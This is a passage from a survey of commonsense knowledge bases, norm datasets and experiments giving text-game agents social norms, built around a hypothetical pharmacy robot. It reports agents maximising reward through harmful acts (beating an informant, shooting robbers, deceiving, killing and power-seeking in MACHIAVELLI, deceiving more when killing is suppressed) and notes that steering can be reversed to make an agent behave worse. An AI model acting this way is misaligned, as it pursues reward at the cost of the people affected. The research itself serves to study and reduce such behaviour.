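| ConceptNet | Facts from the public, online games, dictionaries and other databases |
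| ATOMIC | Common phrases from stories, blogs, books and a list of idioms |
| Social Chemistry 101 | About 62,000 titles of Reddit posts, 12,000 titles from an advice column and 30,000 sentences from short stories |
| NormBank | Places from ConceptNet and film scenes, with behaviours that the language model GPT-3 suggested |

Sap and colleagues selected ATOMIC's events partly by how often they occurred in text. They took only the 10,000 most common events from Google's word counts. If a verb and its details didn't occur together often enough, they replaced the details with a blank, so that "drinks dark roast in the morning" could become "drinks ___ in the morning". The same process would probably turn "PersonX reads another customer's prescription" into "PersonX reads ___". Workers who answered questions about the shortened event would think of books and newspapers. Asking them directly whether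 people would mind wouldn't help, because the question would no longer mention another customer's prescription.

About 71 percent of the situations in *Social Chemistry 101* came from the advice column and the two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly. People write there about quarrels, guilt and cases they aren't sure of. Someone who waits in line at a pharmacy has nothing to confess, but someone who pushes in might, and a worker could then write the rule they broke. A post about unusual behaviour can still lead to a very obvious rule. For the situation "Punching someone", for example, a worker wrote that it is unacceptable to injure a person.

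So these forums contain many norms that nobody would state unprompted, but they favour norms that people break in interesting ways. The confessions forum may be especially useful because it gives people a reason to write about things that nobody saw them do, such as reading a stranger's label. Even there, an act appears only if someone has done it and thought it worth posting about.

Many of the sentences from short stories, by contrast, describe ordinary behaviour. A worker who saw "He waited in line" from Sam's story might write that it is polite to wait your turn. A designer could in principle use this process to recover some of the norms behind a robot's training stories. The process wouldn't produce a rule about the other customers' prescriptions, because no sentence in Sam's story mentions them.

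To get beyond typical behaviour, Ziems and colleagues asked GPT-3 for unexpected things people might do in each setting. Because GPT-3 learned from text, its suggestions probably reflect what people write about, including what they write about as strange. The workers' own additions give some idea of what it missed. When they wanted to add a condition about something else the person was doing, they couldn't find it among the prepared options 59 percent of the time and typed it in themselves, compared with only 9 percent for roles. GPT-3 was much better at listing who is usually in a place than what they might do there.

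He, Fang and colleagues (2022) measured coverage more broadly in *Acquiring and Modeling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization*. They counted how many concepts from Probase appeared in the events of each knowledge base. Probase is a very large catalogue of things and situations that a program gathered from the web.

| Knowledge base | Events | Probase concepts that appear |
|---|---|---|
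| ATOMIC | 24,300 | 0.34% |
| ATOMIC 2020 | 44,000 | 0.76% |
| DISCOS (generated by a program) | 1,103,000 | 8.00% |

These percentages probably understate the coverage for an errand, because a robot can buy medicine without knowing about most of what is on the web. The check also matched words, so it would miss a concept that appeared under another name. Still, DISCOS has 25 times as many events as ATOMIC 2020 but only about ten times the coverage, so adding more events seems an inefficient way to close the gap. Hwang and colleagues reached a similar view, that handwritten knowledge bases will never cover every situation.

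He et al. tried to generalise the existing entries. Their program replaces a detail in an event with a broader concept, so "PersonX gets the flu" becomes "PersonX gets [disease]". It then checks which consequences still make sense. A patient with any disease may want to see a doctor, but not every disease causes a cough. They trained the program on people's judgements of about 92,000 such replacements and 81,000 of the resulting entries. It produced 2.9 million general entries from ATOMIC. Other programs can apply these entries to diseases that no worker wrote about.

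This is the most promising idea so far for unmentioned situations, since a general entry about private documents could cover a prescription label. But choosing the concept is difficult. He et al. point out that a tomato is a vegetable in the kitchen and a fruit in a biology class. Similarly, a prescription label is both a private document and a printed notice, and shops put up printed notices for everyone to read.

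### Missing, false and forbidden

ATOMIC 2020 records that a person with the flu will want to get hydrated, but He and colleagues found no such entry for a person with a cold. A program that treated missing entries as false would infer that people with colds don't want to drink. Treating missing entries as unknown, the usual practice, avoids this error but leaves the agent without guidance about anything that workers didn't mention.

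Negative knowledge would help here, because it separates what is false from what nobody has written down. *NegatER* (Safavi, Zhu and Koutra, 2020) notes that most knowledge bases have none. ConceptNet has a few relations for it, such as NotIsA, but these made up only 3 percent of the ConceptNet entries in a standard test set. ATOMIC 2020 has 2,838 entries about what someone or something doesn't desire (a baker doesn't want bad yeast) and 2,737 about what they do desire. So people can apparently supply negatives about as readily as positives if the format has a place for them, although both numbers are tiny in a collection of 1.33 million entries.

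Programs often make up negative examples by combining entries at random. This produces statements that are false but useless, such as "a lawn mower is in the pantry." Safavi and colleagues wanted false statements that were close enough to the truth to learn from, such as "making coffee involves dropping the mug."

Their program, NegatER, begins by training a language model to tell ConceptNet's entries from randomly altered ones. It then takes a true entry and replaces one of its phrases with a similar phrase from elsewhere in ConceptNet. It discards the result if ConceptNet already contains it, and ranks the rest. One way of ranking uses

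M = ‖∂L(x, true) / ∂Θ‖

where x is the candidate, L is the model's error if the correct label for x is "true", and Θ stands for the model's parameters. M is large if the model would have to change a lot to accept x, and the program ranks those candidates highest. Ranking by the error alone works badly, because the statements with the highest error are mostly nonsense. The published results include that riding a horse involves pedalling and that an air ticket gets you onto a trolley.

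To test whether these negatives were useful, Safavi and colleagues used them to train models to tell true statements from false ones. The false statements in the test came from ConceptNet's own negative entries, which are harder than random ones. The best negatives from NegatER raised accuracy by up to 1.90 percent, a small but statistically significant gain, without anyone having to label negative examples for training. However, Safavi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't guarantee that any given share of its negatives is false. *UnCommonSense* (2022) also aims to produce informative negatives about everyday concepts.

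NegatER has two limitations that matter for the pharmacy robot. It builds candidates only from phrases already in the knowledge base, so it can't produce a warning about an action that no entry names. It also won't discard a true statement as already known if that statement is missing from the knowledge base because it was too obvious to write down. If the language model doesn't identify the statement as true and rank it low, the program could report that buying medicine does not involve walking to the counter.

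Even a perfect version wouldn't supply norms, because being false is different from being forbidden. "Buying medicine involves reading other people's labels" and "Buying medicine involves chatting to the pharmacist" are both false, since neither is necessary, but only the first describes something the robot shouldn't do. The negatives that matter for conduct are the judgements in Social Chemistry 101 and some of the "unexpected" entries in NormBank.

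### Three situations at the pharmacy

Suppose the robot could jump the queue, step behind the counter or read another customer's label, and its stories mention none of these actions. The table shows the kind of entry each resource could hold about them. The entries are invented but follow the form of published ones.

| Situation | ATOMIC | Social Chemistry 101 | NormBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping the queue | Other people feel annoyed | It is rude to jump a queue | Unexpected from a customer, unless the pharmacist has called them forward |
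| Stepping behind the counter | X gets told to leave | You shouldn't go into areas for staff | Expected from a pharmacist, unexpected from a customer |
| Reading another customer's label | Perhaps nothing | It is wrong to read other people's medical details | Expected from a pharmacist, unexpected from a customer |

ConceptNet could contribute the triple (buy medicine, HasPrerequisite, wait in line). As with the driving licence, the robot couldn't tell whether it has to wait because the errand would otherwise fail or because other people would mind. The triple would be more useful to a robot that treated every prerequisite as compulsory, but ConceptNet has no relation that would mark the other two situations as wrong.

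Penalising a robot for whatever ATOMIC lists as making others feel bad would avoid the need for a list of rules, but it wouldn't reliably teach the robot what people mind. In one of ATOMIC's published entries, others feel worried when X calls the police, so the penalty would discourage the robot from reporting a burglary. It would also fail to discourage the robot from reading the label. Sap and colleagues asked workers whether an event affects anyone else before asking about other people's reactions. If the other customer doesn't notice the robot reading, a worker could reasonably answer no, which would leave the entry blank.

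A rule of thumb works better for the label because it applies to the act rather than its effects. It works less well for the counter. A rule against entering staff areas is sound advice for Sam, but some pharmacies might want the robot to collect its order from a shelf at the back. NormBank's conditions are meant to handle such differences. In its best-known example, which is very close to this case, drinking coffee in a café is encouraged for a customer but not for a barista on duty. The robot would still need to know its own role, since it is doing a customer's errand but isn't a customer, and the people who wrote the norms were thinking of human beings.

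### What people still have to decide

A designer who uses these resources doesn't have to think of the rule against reading labels, which saves work compared with specifying rules by hand. Hundreds of workers have already written rules, and any number of robots can use them. But the designer, or a program the designer trusts, still has to do several things before a rule can affect the robot's behaviour.

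Anyone using a knowledge base has to find the entries that apply. Romero and Razniewski note that Ascent, a knowledge base extracted from the web, has 2,800 statements about elephants, so the hard part is ranking them. A bad ranking of norms can change what the robot does, for example if it finds the rule about wanting revenge but not the one about injuring people. In other situations, the relevant rules may be missing. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that many situations in Social Chemistry 101 have only a few rules, most of which support one side. Its remedy was to create more rules by replacing phrases such as "it is okay" with their opposites. This provides rules on both sides but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

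The next problem is grounding, as with Quixote, but here the text describes a prohibition. The meaning of "stepping behind the counter" is obvious to a person. But a robot with a long arm could take a bottle from the shelves while its wheels stayed on the customers' side, and a literal match would not detect the violation. A designer could define being behind the counter more broadly, but that would be a new rule for a particular situation, which the knowledge base was supposed to make unnecessary.

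Each knowledge base also records the norms of particular people, so the choice of knowledge base affects whose manners a robot learns. Forbes and colleagues limited their study to English-speaking cultures in North America, and give kissing someone on the cheek as an example of a greeting that other cultures judge differently. NormBank allows a condition for each of 195 countries, but all its workers lived in the United States in 2022, so an entry about manners in a Japanese pharmacy may describe what Americans imagine those manners to be.

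Ziems and colleagues would object to some of this. They describe NormBank as a record of what people expect, not what anyone ought to do, and they require users to confirm that they won't take it as advice. The designer, not the workers, decides to turn "unexpected" into a penalty. Most people would be happy with that decision for the labels, but less happy if the robot also avoided everything that was merely unusual, such as letting someone with a crying baby go first.

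Finally, the robot needs a weight for each norm. Social Chemistry 101 helps more here than the other resources because workers rated how bad each action is and how many people would agree. To draw a chart, Forbes and colleagues multiplied these ratings into a score from −8 to 8. They warn that multiplying such ratings isn't strictly legitimate and that the chart supports no quantitative claims. The workers chose from a few ordered labels, so their answers don't show that a rating of −2 is twice as bad as −1, or how bad either is compared with waiting one more turn.

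A designer could use one rule to convert all norms into penalties, such as a penalty of 5 for anything most people consider very bad. This is much less work than setting a separate penalty for each situation. But the penalty needed to stop the robot from pushing in depends on the length of the line, so a penalty of 5 would make it wait if the line takes five turns but not if it takes ten.

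## Experiments with agents given commonsense or norms

A robot given the information that pharmacies have counters can head for the counter. If it is also given the information that customers mind queue-jumping, it can exclude queue-jumping from the actions it considers, or subtract from its reward each time it jumps the queue. Outside knowledge can change an agent's representation of its surroundings, its choice of actions or its reward, and the results depend a good deal on which it changes.

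Most of the experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and use text games. These are suitable because everything in them is already in words, which a program can look up in a knowledge base or pass to a classifier. A robot in a real pharmacy would first have to convert its camera footage into words.

### Where the apple goes

*Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues, 2020) introduced TextWorld Commonsense, a set of games in which an agent tidies a house. Each game scatters objects around one or two rooms, and the agent earns a point for each object it puts where it belongs, such as an apple in the refrigerator.

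At each step, a program picks out the nouns in the game's description and looks them up in ConceptNet, the collection of everyday facts. The version that worked best keeps only the facts that link an object the agent is carrying to a place the agent could put it. A neural network combines these facts with the description and scores the available actions. The agent uses the points it earns to learn which facts are worth acting on.

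The table gives the results for games with two or three objects in one room. An attempt ends after 50 steps at most.

| Knowledge added | Steps, familiar objects | Points earned | Steps, new objects | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 74% | 43.7 | 52% |
| Facts that a program looked up in ConceptNet | 34.7 | 78% | 41.0 | 56% |
| Facts that people picked from ConceptNet | 29.3 | 88% | 40.0 | 71% |
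| Word vectors trained partly on ConceptNet | 27.1 | 85% | 34.5 | 80% |
| Those word vectors and looked-up facts | 25.1 | 87% | 33.4 | 71% |

The looked-up facts saved about three steps, which is less than the typical variation between training runs. Facts that people picked from the same knowledge base helped more, so part of the difficulty is finding the right entries. In the hardest tidying games, with six or seven objects, the looked-up facts made almost no difference. *Enhancing Text-based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (2020), an earlier paper on the same problem, reported that too much commonsense knowledge could overwhelm an agent.

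Only 12.2 percent of the correct places in the games match a single ConceptNet entry, though 66.1 percent are within three links of the object. To learn that a cap goes on a hat rack, for example, the agent has to follow links from "cap" to "head" to "hat" to "hat rack". Adjectives add to the difficulty because they can change where an object belongs, as when grey underpants might go in the clothes drier but dirty grey underpants go in the washing machine.

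People who played the same games needed close to the fewest possible steps. The easiest games take two steps, one to pick up the object and one to put it away, but the best agent averaged nearly 12 steps on them.

Murugesan and colleagues compiled the correct places for 190 objects by hand, using vocabulary pages for people learning English, partly to make sure the answers didn't come from ConceptNet. Ten people then checked a sample. They judged the correct places sensible 96 percent of the time, but also accepted 16 percent of the places that the game would count as wrong.

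These games measure how quickly an agent finds the actions that its reward already marks as correct. An agent that knows nothing about kitchens can try the apple on every surface until it scores a point. No one in the simulated house objects to the wrong placements, so the agent loses only time by making them.

### A bathroom with no shower in the description

In *Playing Text-Based Games with Common Sense*, Dambekodi, Frazier and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing what happens when a writer leaves out the obvious. They used *9:05*, the game about getting to work that Peng and colleagues later used for Story Shaping. The player has to use the sink, toilet and shower before leaving home. Dambekodi and colleagues deleted every mention of them from the bathroom's description but left the objects in the game. They note that a person might not bother to mention these objects when describing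 a bathroom.

Their baseline agent builds a graph of facts from what it reads and rejects any command that mentions an object missing from the graph. They compared it with three agents that had some source of common sense:

- One used COMET, a language model trained on ConceptNet, to add things that a place probably has.
- One used a question-answering language model, ALBERT, to fill in the graph by answering questions about the surroundings.
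- One left the graph alone and used the language model BERT to favour commands that plausibly follow the earlier ones.

The first two agents used the sink, toilet and shower even though the text never mentioned them. The baseline and the agent that used BERT reached the bathroom but got no further. A preference for sensible commands didn't help because "enter shower" was never among the commands the agent could choose from.

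This is good evidence that stored common sense can restore a mundane step, but it comes from one game, with four runs per agent, and few rooms are as predictable as a bathroom. The experiment shows that inferred objects can make up for an omission, but it doesn't measure how much harm the omission does, because the baseline had also got stuck in the bathroom when the description was complete.

Dambekodi and colleagues still had to write part of the reward by hand. The original game gives a single point after 25 to 30 actions in the right order, which is too rare for an agent to learn from. They added a point for each of six checkpoints, the last of which was getting into the shower that COMET had made available to the agent.

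The same method could make the pharmacy robot behave worse. A robot that doesn't know about other customers' prescriptions won't read them. If a model such as COMET adds labels, drawers and a staff door to what the robot knows about the shop, the robot has more ways to finish its errand quickly but still doesn't know which of them people mind.

ConceptNet and language models also inherit some of the omissions in text. Tanaka, Kimura and Tatsubori (2022), in *Commonsense Knowledge from Scene Graphs for Textual Environments*, therefore tried Visual Genome, which records the objects in pictures and how they relate. A photograph of a bathroom includes the sink whether or not a writer would mention it. This could help with steps that stories leave out, but a photograph of a pharmacy can't show that people would object if a customer went behind the counter.

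### Why Goofus is useful

*Goofus & Gallant* is a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Its two characters face the same everyday situation, and Goofus always behaves badly while Gallant behaves well. *Learning Norms from Stories* describes a program that learned from the strip to classify behaviour as normative (in line with social norms) or non-normative.

Here is how the strip might deal with the pharmacy (the example is invented):

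> Goofus picks up another customer's bag to see what is in it. Gallant looks at the posters while he waits.

Sam also left the other customers' bags alone, but his story leaves this out because nothing happened. When Goofus breaks the norm, there is an event to report, and his name alone marks him as the bad example. In an ordinary story, a program would have to infer that.

Pairing Goofus with Gallant also helps. A program that reads only that Gallant looked at the posters might conclude that customers should look at posters. Goofus is in the same shop with the same time to fill, so the bag is more likely to be what matters. Grice's maxim of quantity is also less of an obstacle, because the readers are children still learning manners, so a writer can state the obvious without misleading them.

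The writers still choose what to include. Goofus has to do things that a child might do and a parent might want to correct, so the strip probably has plenty about sharing and interrupting and nothing about tampering with medicine. Like picture books, teaching stories include things that other writers would think not worth saying, but they still leave some out.

The program learned from strips published between 1995 and 2017, which provided 1,387 sentences. The researchers replaced the characters' names with pronouns and used half the sentences for training. The best classifier, a version of BERT, classified 90.8 percent of the rest correctly, compared with 61.4 percent for BERT without training on the comic. Twenty people who did the same task averaged 81.8 percent. The training sentences needed no further labelling, because the comic's writers had already given each action to one character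 or the other.

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, report that the classifier, without further training, was 83 and 85 percent accurate on two other kinds of text, plot ideas from a 1920s manual for writers and summaries of science fiction. However, the tests contained mostly clear cases, because the researchers dropped sentences when the paid workers who labelled them disagreed too much. This reduced one set from 900 sentences to 555 and the other from 800 to 445. The researchers had also asked the workers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising, so the labels may mix unusual behaviour with wrong behaviour, as NormBank's do.

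The comic shows which behaviour is wrong more clearly than it shows why. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2022), workers named the principle behind each panel, and the researchers grouped the answers into 13 kinds, such as patience and cleanliness. The best program's first choice was the right principle 32 percent of the time, while people who worked from a written description were right only 14 percent of the time. If Goofus reads from someone else's bag, his mistake could be a lack of respect, politeness or caution, and each of these principles would apply to different situations.

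### From the comic to the post office

Al Nahian and colleagues put the classifier into agents in 2021, with three small text games that they built for the purpose. Some of the agents used it to change the reward:

r′ = r × (n − b)

Here r is the game's reward for an action, and n and b are the classifier's scores for the action being normative and non-normative. A simpler version left out b. Another agent kept the game's reward but multiplied its preference for each action by n − b before choosing.

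Because the formula multiplies the game's reward, r′ is zero for any action whose game reward is zero, whatever the classifier's scores are. A robot with this reward would get no penalty for reading other people's labels, since the errand gives no reward for that. The formula is worse for a reward like Quixote's, which subtracts 1 for each extra action. If n − b were −0.5 for pushing in, r′ would be −1 × −0.5 = 0.5, so the robot would be rewarded for it.

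In Clerk World, the agent works in a post office and earns rewards for stamping forms. It can stop to help a customer or a colleague, but each time it does, one form stops giving a reward. The agents with an altered reward hardly ever helped, as the formula would suggest, because helping earns no reward for it to multiply. The agent with altered preferences helped often and earned about 40 percent of the best score. The formula doesn't explain all the results, since in another game, about getting ready for a match, an agent with an altered reward spent about 40 percent of its actions on optional things such as helping teammates.

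The task and norms conflict most clearly in Superhero World, where the agent has to stop a bank robbery. The quickest way is to beat an informant and shoot the robbers, and the baseline agent learned to do this. The agents with an altered reward almost always took the longer, peaceful route and still earned the full task reward. The agent with altered preferences favoured the peaceful route less consistently.

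The classifier's scores make it a little surprising that this worked. Fifty paid workers described the actions in their own words, and the table shows the average result for some of those actions.

| Action | Normative | Non-normative |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Prompt the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
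| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

By these scores, walking south is worse than beating an informant, and shooting the robbers is slightly better than persuading them to surrender. High accuracy on sentences from the comic evidently didn't extend to short descriptions of an agent's actions. An agent in Superhero World also went from strongly preferring peaceful actions to choosing a mixture when one of three sets of descriptions was used for the same actions.

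The researchers also wrote the labels used to judge the agents. They counted an action as normative if it wasn't part of the quickest solution and didn't cause the agent to fail. Taken literally, this definition would include making fun of teammates, so the 40 percent figure may overstate how kindly the agent behaved. For Superhero World they compared peaceful actions with violent ones directly, so that result is easier to trust.

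### A ban works better than a fine

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tested norms in much larger games, using 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code. They marked wherever the player could do something good or bad and rated its seriousness from 1 to 3. The resulting test environments are named Jiminy Cricket, after Pinocchio's conscience. The labels are for scoring agents, which are supposed to learn right and wrong from another source.

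The games' rewards are a poor guide to moral behaviour. In expert solutions, 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points were immoral. Elsewhere, the reward does not distinguish moral from immoral actions. In one scene, the agent earns zero whether it helps a victim, ignores him, steals from him or destroys evidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave their agent an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on people's judgements of everyday conduct. Before each choice, the agent estimates the long-run reward Q of every action it is considering. If the model's score for how immoral an action is exceeds a threshold, the program subtracts 10:

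Q′ = Q − 10

Since the games' rewards seldom make up such a difference, this effectively bans immoral actions. The researchers also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever the agent did something immoral, which discourages such actions without ruling them out. They repeated both experiments with the students' labels in place of the language model, to see how well each method would work with perfect knowledge of which actions were immoral.

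| Agent | Immorality per attempt | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Fine, language model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Ban, language model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Fine, perfect labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban, perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The ban based on the language model's labels cut immorality by 39 percent (the paper's text gives 64 percent, which doesn't match its table) and barely reduced progress. With perfect labels, the ban removed nearly all of the rest. The fine, with the same perfect labels, left nearly ten times as much immorality as the ban. As with the pharmacy robot, the penalty was probably too small, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't report results for a larger one.

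With a single large penalty, the designer doesn't have to weigh each norm separately. In the pharmacy, subtracting 10 from the value of pushing in would lower it from 0.8 to −9.2, and the robot would wait in any line of up to 25 turns. But the same penalty applies to every action the model flags, so the robot would treat a minor discourtesy as seriously as a robbery. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting more for actions the model flagged with higher confidence. The agent then behaved worse and completed less of the games, probably because the model's scores were too noisy.

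Their model was also limited because it read only the command, in the form "I take wallet", without the description of the scene. The command doesn't specify whose wallet it is. "I read label" would presumably pass as well, whether the label belonged to Sam's sister or to the woman next in line.

### Keeping wrong acts off the list

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, used a much larger store of norms and applied it at an earlier stage. The norms came from Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday behaviour, including rules from Social Chemistry 101. Delphi was too slow to consult at every step, so they used it to train a smaller program that suggests commands for the agent to choose from.

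The smaller program learned from records of people and expert programs playing other text games. Each example counted in proportion to

1 − P(bad)

where P(bad) is the probability, according to Delphi, that the action was bad in its context. An action with a probability of 0.9 therefore counted only a tenth as much as one with a probability of zero. The program learned to suggest bad actions less often, and the agent, called GALAD, then learned to play for points with the suggestions it got. An action that never makes the list can't tempt the agent, however many points it would earn.

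| Agent | Harm | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No norms | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ban | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| The same ban, with more game records | 2.16 | 3.62% |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD with a penalty in the reward | 1.53 | 2.45% |
| GALAD with a ban based on perfect labels | 0.45 | 3.52% |

These figures come from the Jiminy Cricket games but aren't weighted by how serious each act was, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table. Ammanabrolu and colleagues report a 25 percent reduction in harm divided by progress, compared with the earlier ban. They divide by progress because agents that get further have more chances to do harm. Without this adjustment, harm fell by about 15 percent.

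Adding game records without Delphi's judgements raised harm from 1.48 to 2.16. The records taught the agent more actions, and players of adventure games often steal and break in. Adding a penalty to GALAD's reward increased harm and reduced progress. Ammanabrolu and colleagues suggest that an agent has trouble learning from two conflicting goals, and that it's easier to settle what is acceptable before the agent starts learning the task.

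The approach has a drawback that these games don't measure. If the program never suggests pushing in, the robot will wait however long the line is, even when the pharmacist is waving it forward. A designer wouldn't have to set a weight for pushing in, but the agent couldn't weigh pushing in against anything else.

All the agents earned less than 4 percent of the available score on average, so they had few opportunities to do harm or to recover missing steps. In Hendrycks and colleagues' measurements, experts who finished the games caused 0.14 units of immorality per percentage point of progress, compared with 0.52 for the agent with the language model's ban. The agents still did a lot of unnecessary harm relative to their progress.

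### Steering an agent after training

The most recent of these experiments changes the behaviour of agents that have already learned their task. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of options. People have labelled the options that involve acts such as deception, killing, stealing or gaining power.

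Mujtaba and colleagues trained agents to score points in ten of the games. Separately, they trained classifiers on labelled options from other games in the benchmark, one for each kind of bad behaviour. The classifiers were right 88.8 percent of the time on average. When the agent plays, a program mixes the two:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P(a | points) + α × P(a | norms)

π(a) is the probability that the agent picks option a. The first P reflects which options the agent expects to earn points, and the second favours options that the classifier considers harmless. With α at 0, the agent plays only for points, and with α at 1, the classifier decides everything.

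| Agent | Share of points earned | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Picks options at random | 12.0% | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7% | 162 |
| Artificial conscience during training | 27.7% | 106 |
| Steered afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 |
| Steered afterwards, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 |
| Perfect labels | 13.1% | 82 |

The artificial conscience, which an earlier team had developed, looks like the better trade-off. It removed most of the extra violations and lowered the score by only 2 percentage points. Steering halfway led to slightly fewer violations but lowered the score by nearly half. Full steering left the agent with no more points than random play, because at α = 1 the agent ignores what it has learned about the game.

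Steering was better than the artificial conscience at preventing the specific behaviour each classifier targeted. Killing, for example, fell from 162 to 50 with full steering, compared with 102 for the artificial conscience. Steering also works on an agent that someone else has trained, without the hours of retraining that each game requires. A designer could change α from one day to the next. However, Mujtaba and colleagues ran the method in reverse and showed that it can also make a well-behaved agent worse.

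In experiments with game-playing agents, suppressing one kind of violation sometimes encouraged another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive more, probably because the games often let the player lie instead of kill. Similarly, a penalty for robbery led the pharmacy robot to jump the queue instead.

### Steps, prohibitions and who wrote the labels

None of these experiments tests missing steps and missing prohibitions together. The studies that add commonsense knowledge to the agent's representation of its surroundings don't measure norms, and the studies of norms measure steps only through the overall score.

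| Experiment | Missing steps | Bad behaviour | Task score | Written or labelled by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying with looked-up facts | About 3 fewer actions | Not tested | 74% to 78% | Correct places for 190 objects |
| *9:05* with deleted objects | Recovered | Not tested | From 2 points to at least 6 | Rewards for six checkpoints |
| Superhero World, altered reward | Not tested | Peaceful route almost always | Unchanged | The game and its labels |
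| Jiminy Cricket, ban | Not tested | Down 39% | 3.68% to 3.64% | Labels throughout 25 games |
| GALAD, compared with that ban | Not tested | Down 15% | 3.39% to 3.76% | The same labels |
| MACHIAVELLI, full steering | Not tested | Down 42% | 29.7% to 11.9% | Labels for training and for scoring |

Adding norms need not lower an agent's score much. In Jiminy Cricket, even a nearly complete ban on immoral acts left the score almost unchanged, so most of the harm there was unnecessary. The loss was larger in Clerk World because, by design, the agent lost a form for every kind act. An agent's loss of score therefore depends heavily on how often its task rewards bad behaviour, and nobody has measured this for ordinary errands.

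Stored judgements can also save a designer from writing rules for each game. Hendrycks and colleagues' classifier and Delphi both reduced harm in games that neither had been trained on. The MACHIAVELLI classifiers are weaker evidence because they learned from labels people wrote for other games in the same benchmark.

People wrote the labels used for scoring in every case, and those labels are open to dispute. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed workers 210 labelled moments from the Jiminy Cricket games, along with the 15 turns before each. The workers agreed with the original label of good or bad 67 percent of the time. The students who wrote the original labels had judged each act without regard to earlier events in the game, so breaking into a house was always bad, even if the player had a good reason. An agent that behaved as the workers preferred would therefore lose marks for some of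 its actions.

A more basic limitation is that the games are stories too. Their writers included burglaries, murders and lies because these make a good plot, and left out most of the dull ways to annoy a stranger. Dambekodi and colleagues could delete the shower from the text and still use it in their test because it remained in the game. But the students who read 400,000 lines of code could label only what the writers had programmed. If no game contains another customer's prescription, an agent can get a perfect score without ever having the chance to read one.

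## Tests of language models on unstated knowledge and norms

A commonsense knowledge base can't help with another customer's prescription unless it has an entry that applies. A language model will answer almost any question about a pharmacy, including one nobody has asked before, so a robot could ask one directly and its designer wouldn't have to search for entries. But a language model learns mostly by predicting words in text that people wrote for other people, so it may have the same gaps as the stories.

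### What early models learned from text

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated some of Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, leading models at the time. The models completed sentences such as "The person is ...", for which BERT's top verb was "killed". Shwartz and Choi compared the score for each verb with American statistics on how often such things happen. The models matched the statistics less closely than plain word counts from the web did, scoring between 3.08 and 3.77 on a measure of mismatch where zero is perfect, compared with 2.94 for the counts. The models did better than the counts on blinking and eating but worse on breathing, and they exaggerated dying even more than the counts did.

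The models had learned some facts that are too dull for most stories. Given a prompt in which a man turned on a faucet, GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, wrote that the water started running in a steady stream. But in one of GPT-2's continuations, the man's blood sprayed everywhere.

Shwartz and Choi also tried sentences about disappointed expectations, which Gordon and Schubert had used to find rules. Adding them mostly made the models slightly worse at picking the more likely of two outcomes, because the word "not" had little effect. For example, a model could rate it plausible that a cook ran out of onions but, for some reason, his eyes did not water.

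In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) studied the colours of objects, a narrower subject for which they could get better data. They asked paid workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. "Green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books, and the text-only models had learned from text with the same bias. The colours these models predicted correlated at about 0.63 with the word counts but only 0.40 to 0.43 with the workers' ratings. The models did worst on objects that have one typical colour, since writers have the least reason to mention it. A model that had also learned from images came closer to the workers' ratings.

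Conduct involves events, and Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested models' knowledge of events in *Event knowledge in large language models*. They gave five models pairs of sentences and checked which sentence each model assigned the higher probability. When one event was possible and the other impossible, as with a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher, the models chose correctly 96 percent of the time on average. When both were possible but one was unlikely, as with a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny, they chose correctly 78 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for people. Larger models did better on these pairs, but the largest reached only 84 percent.

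A customer can easily read a stranger's label, so the pharmacy robot would need the harder distinction. It would then also need to tell unlikely behaviour from wrong behaviour, since the two aren't always the same. These models are tiny by today's standards, and none had the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. But their trouble with "not" also appeared in some newer models that learned from billions of captions.

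### Whether more captions help

Kamath and colleagues found that the captions they counted seldom mention where things are, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened before or after. They also tested models trained on such captions. In each test, the model must give the right caption or number for a picture.

The test of negation asks a program to choose the one true caption for a picture. If the picture shows an empty red plastic chair, the options might be a chair that is not red, not plastic, not empty or not wooden, and only the last is true. A program that ignores "not" will tend to pick a caption that names a property the chair has, so it will score below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

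| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 11% | 25% | 50% |
| OpenCLIP, a small version | 31% | 43% | 12% | 59% |
| OpenCLIP, a large version | 26% | 60% | 13% | 59% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 88% | 84% | 41% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 91% | 22% | 95% |
| o1 | 98% | 88% | 65% | 97% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

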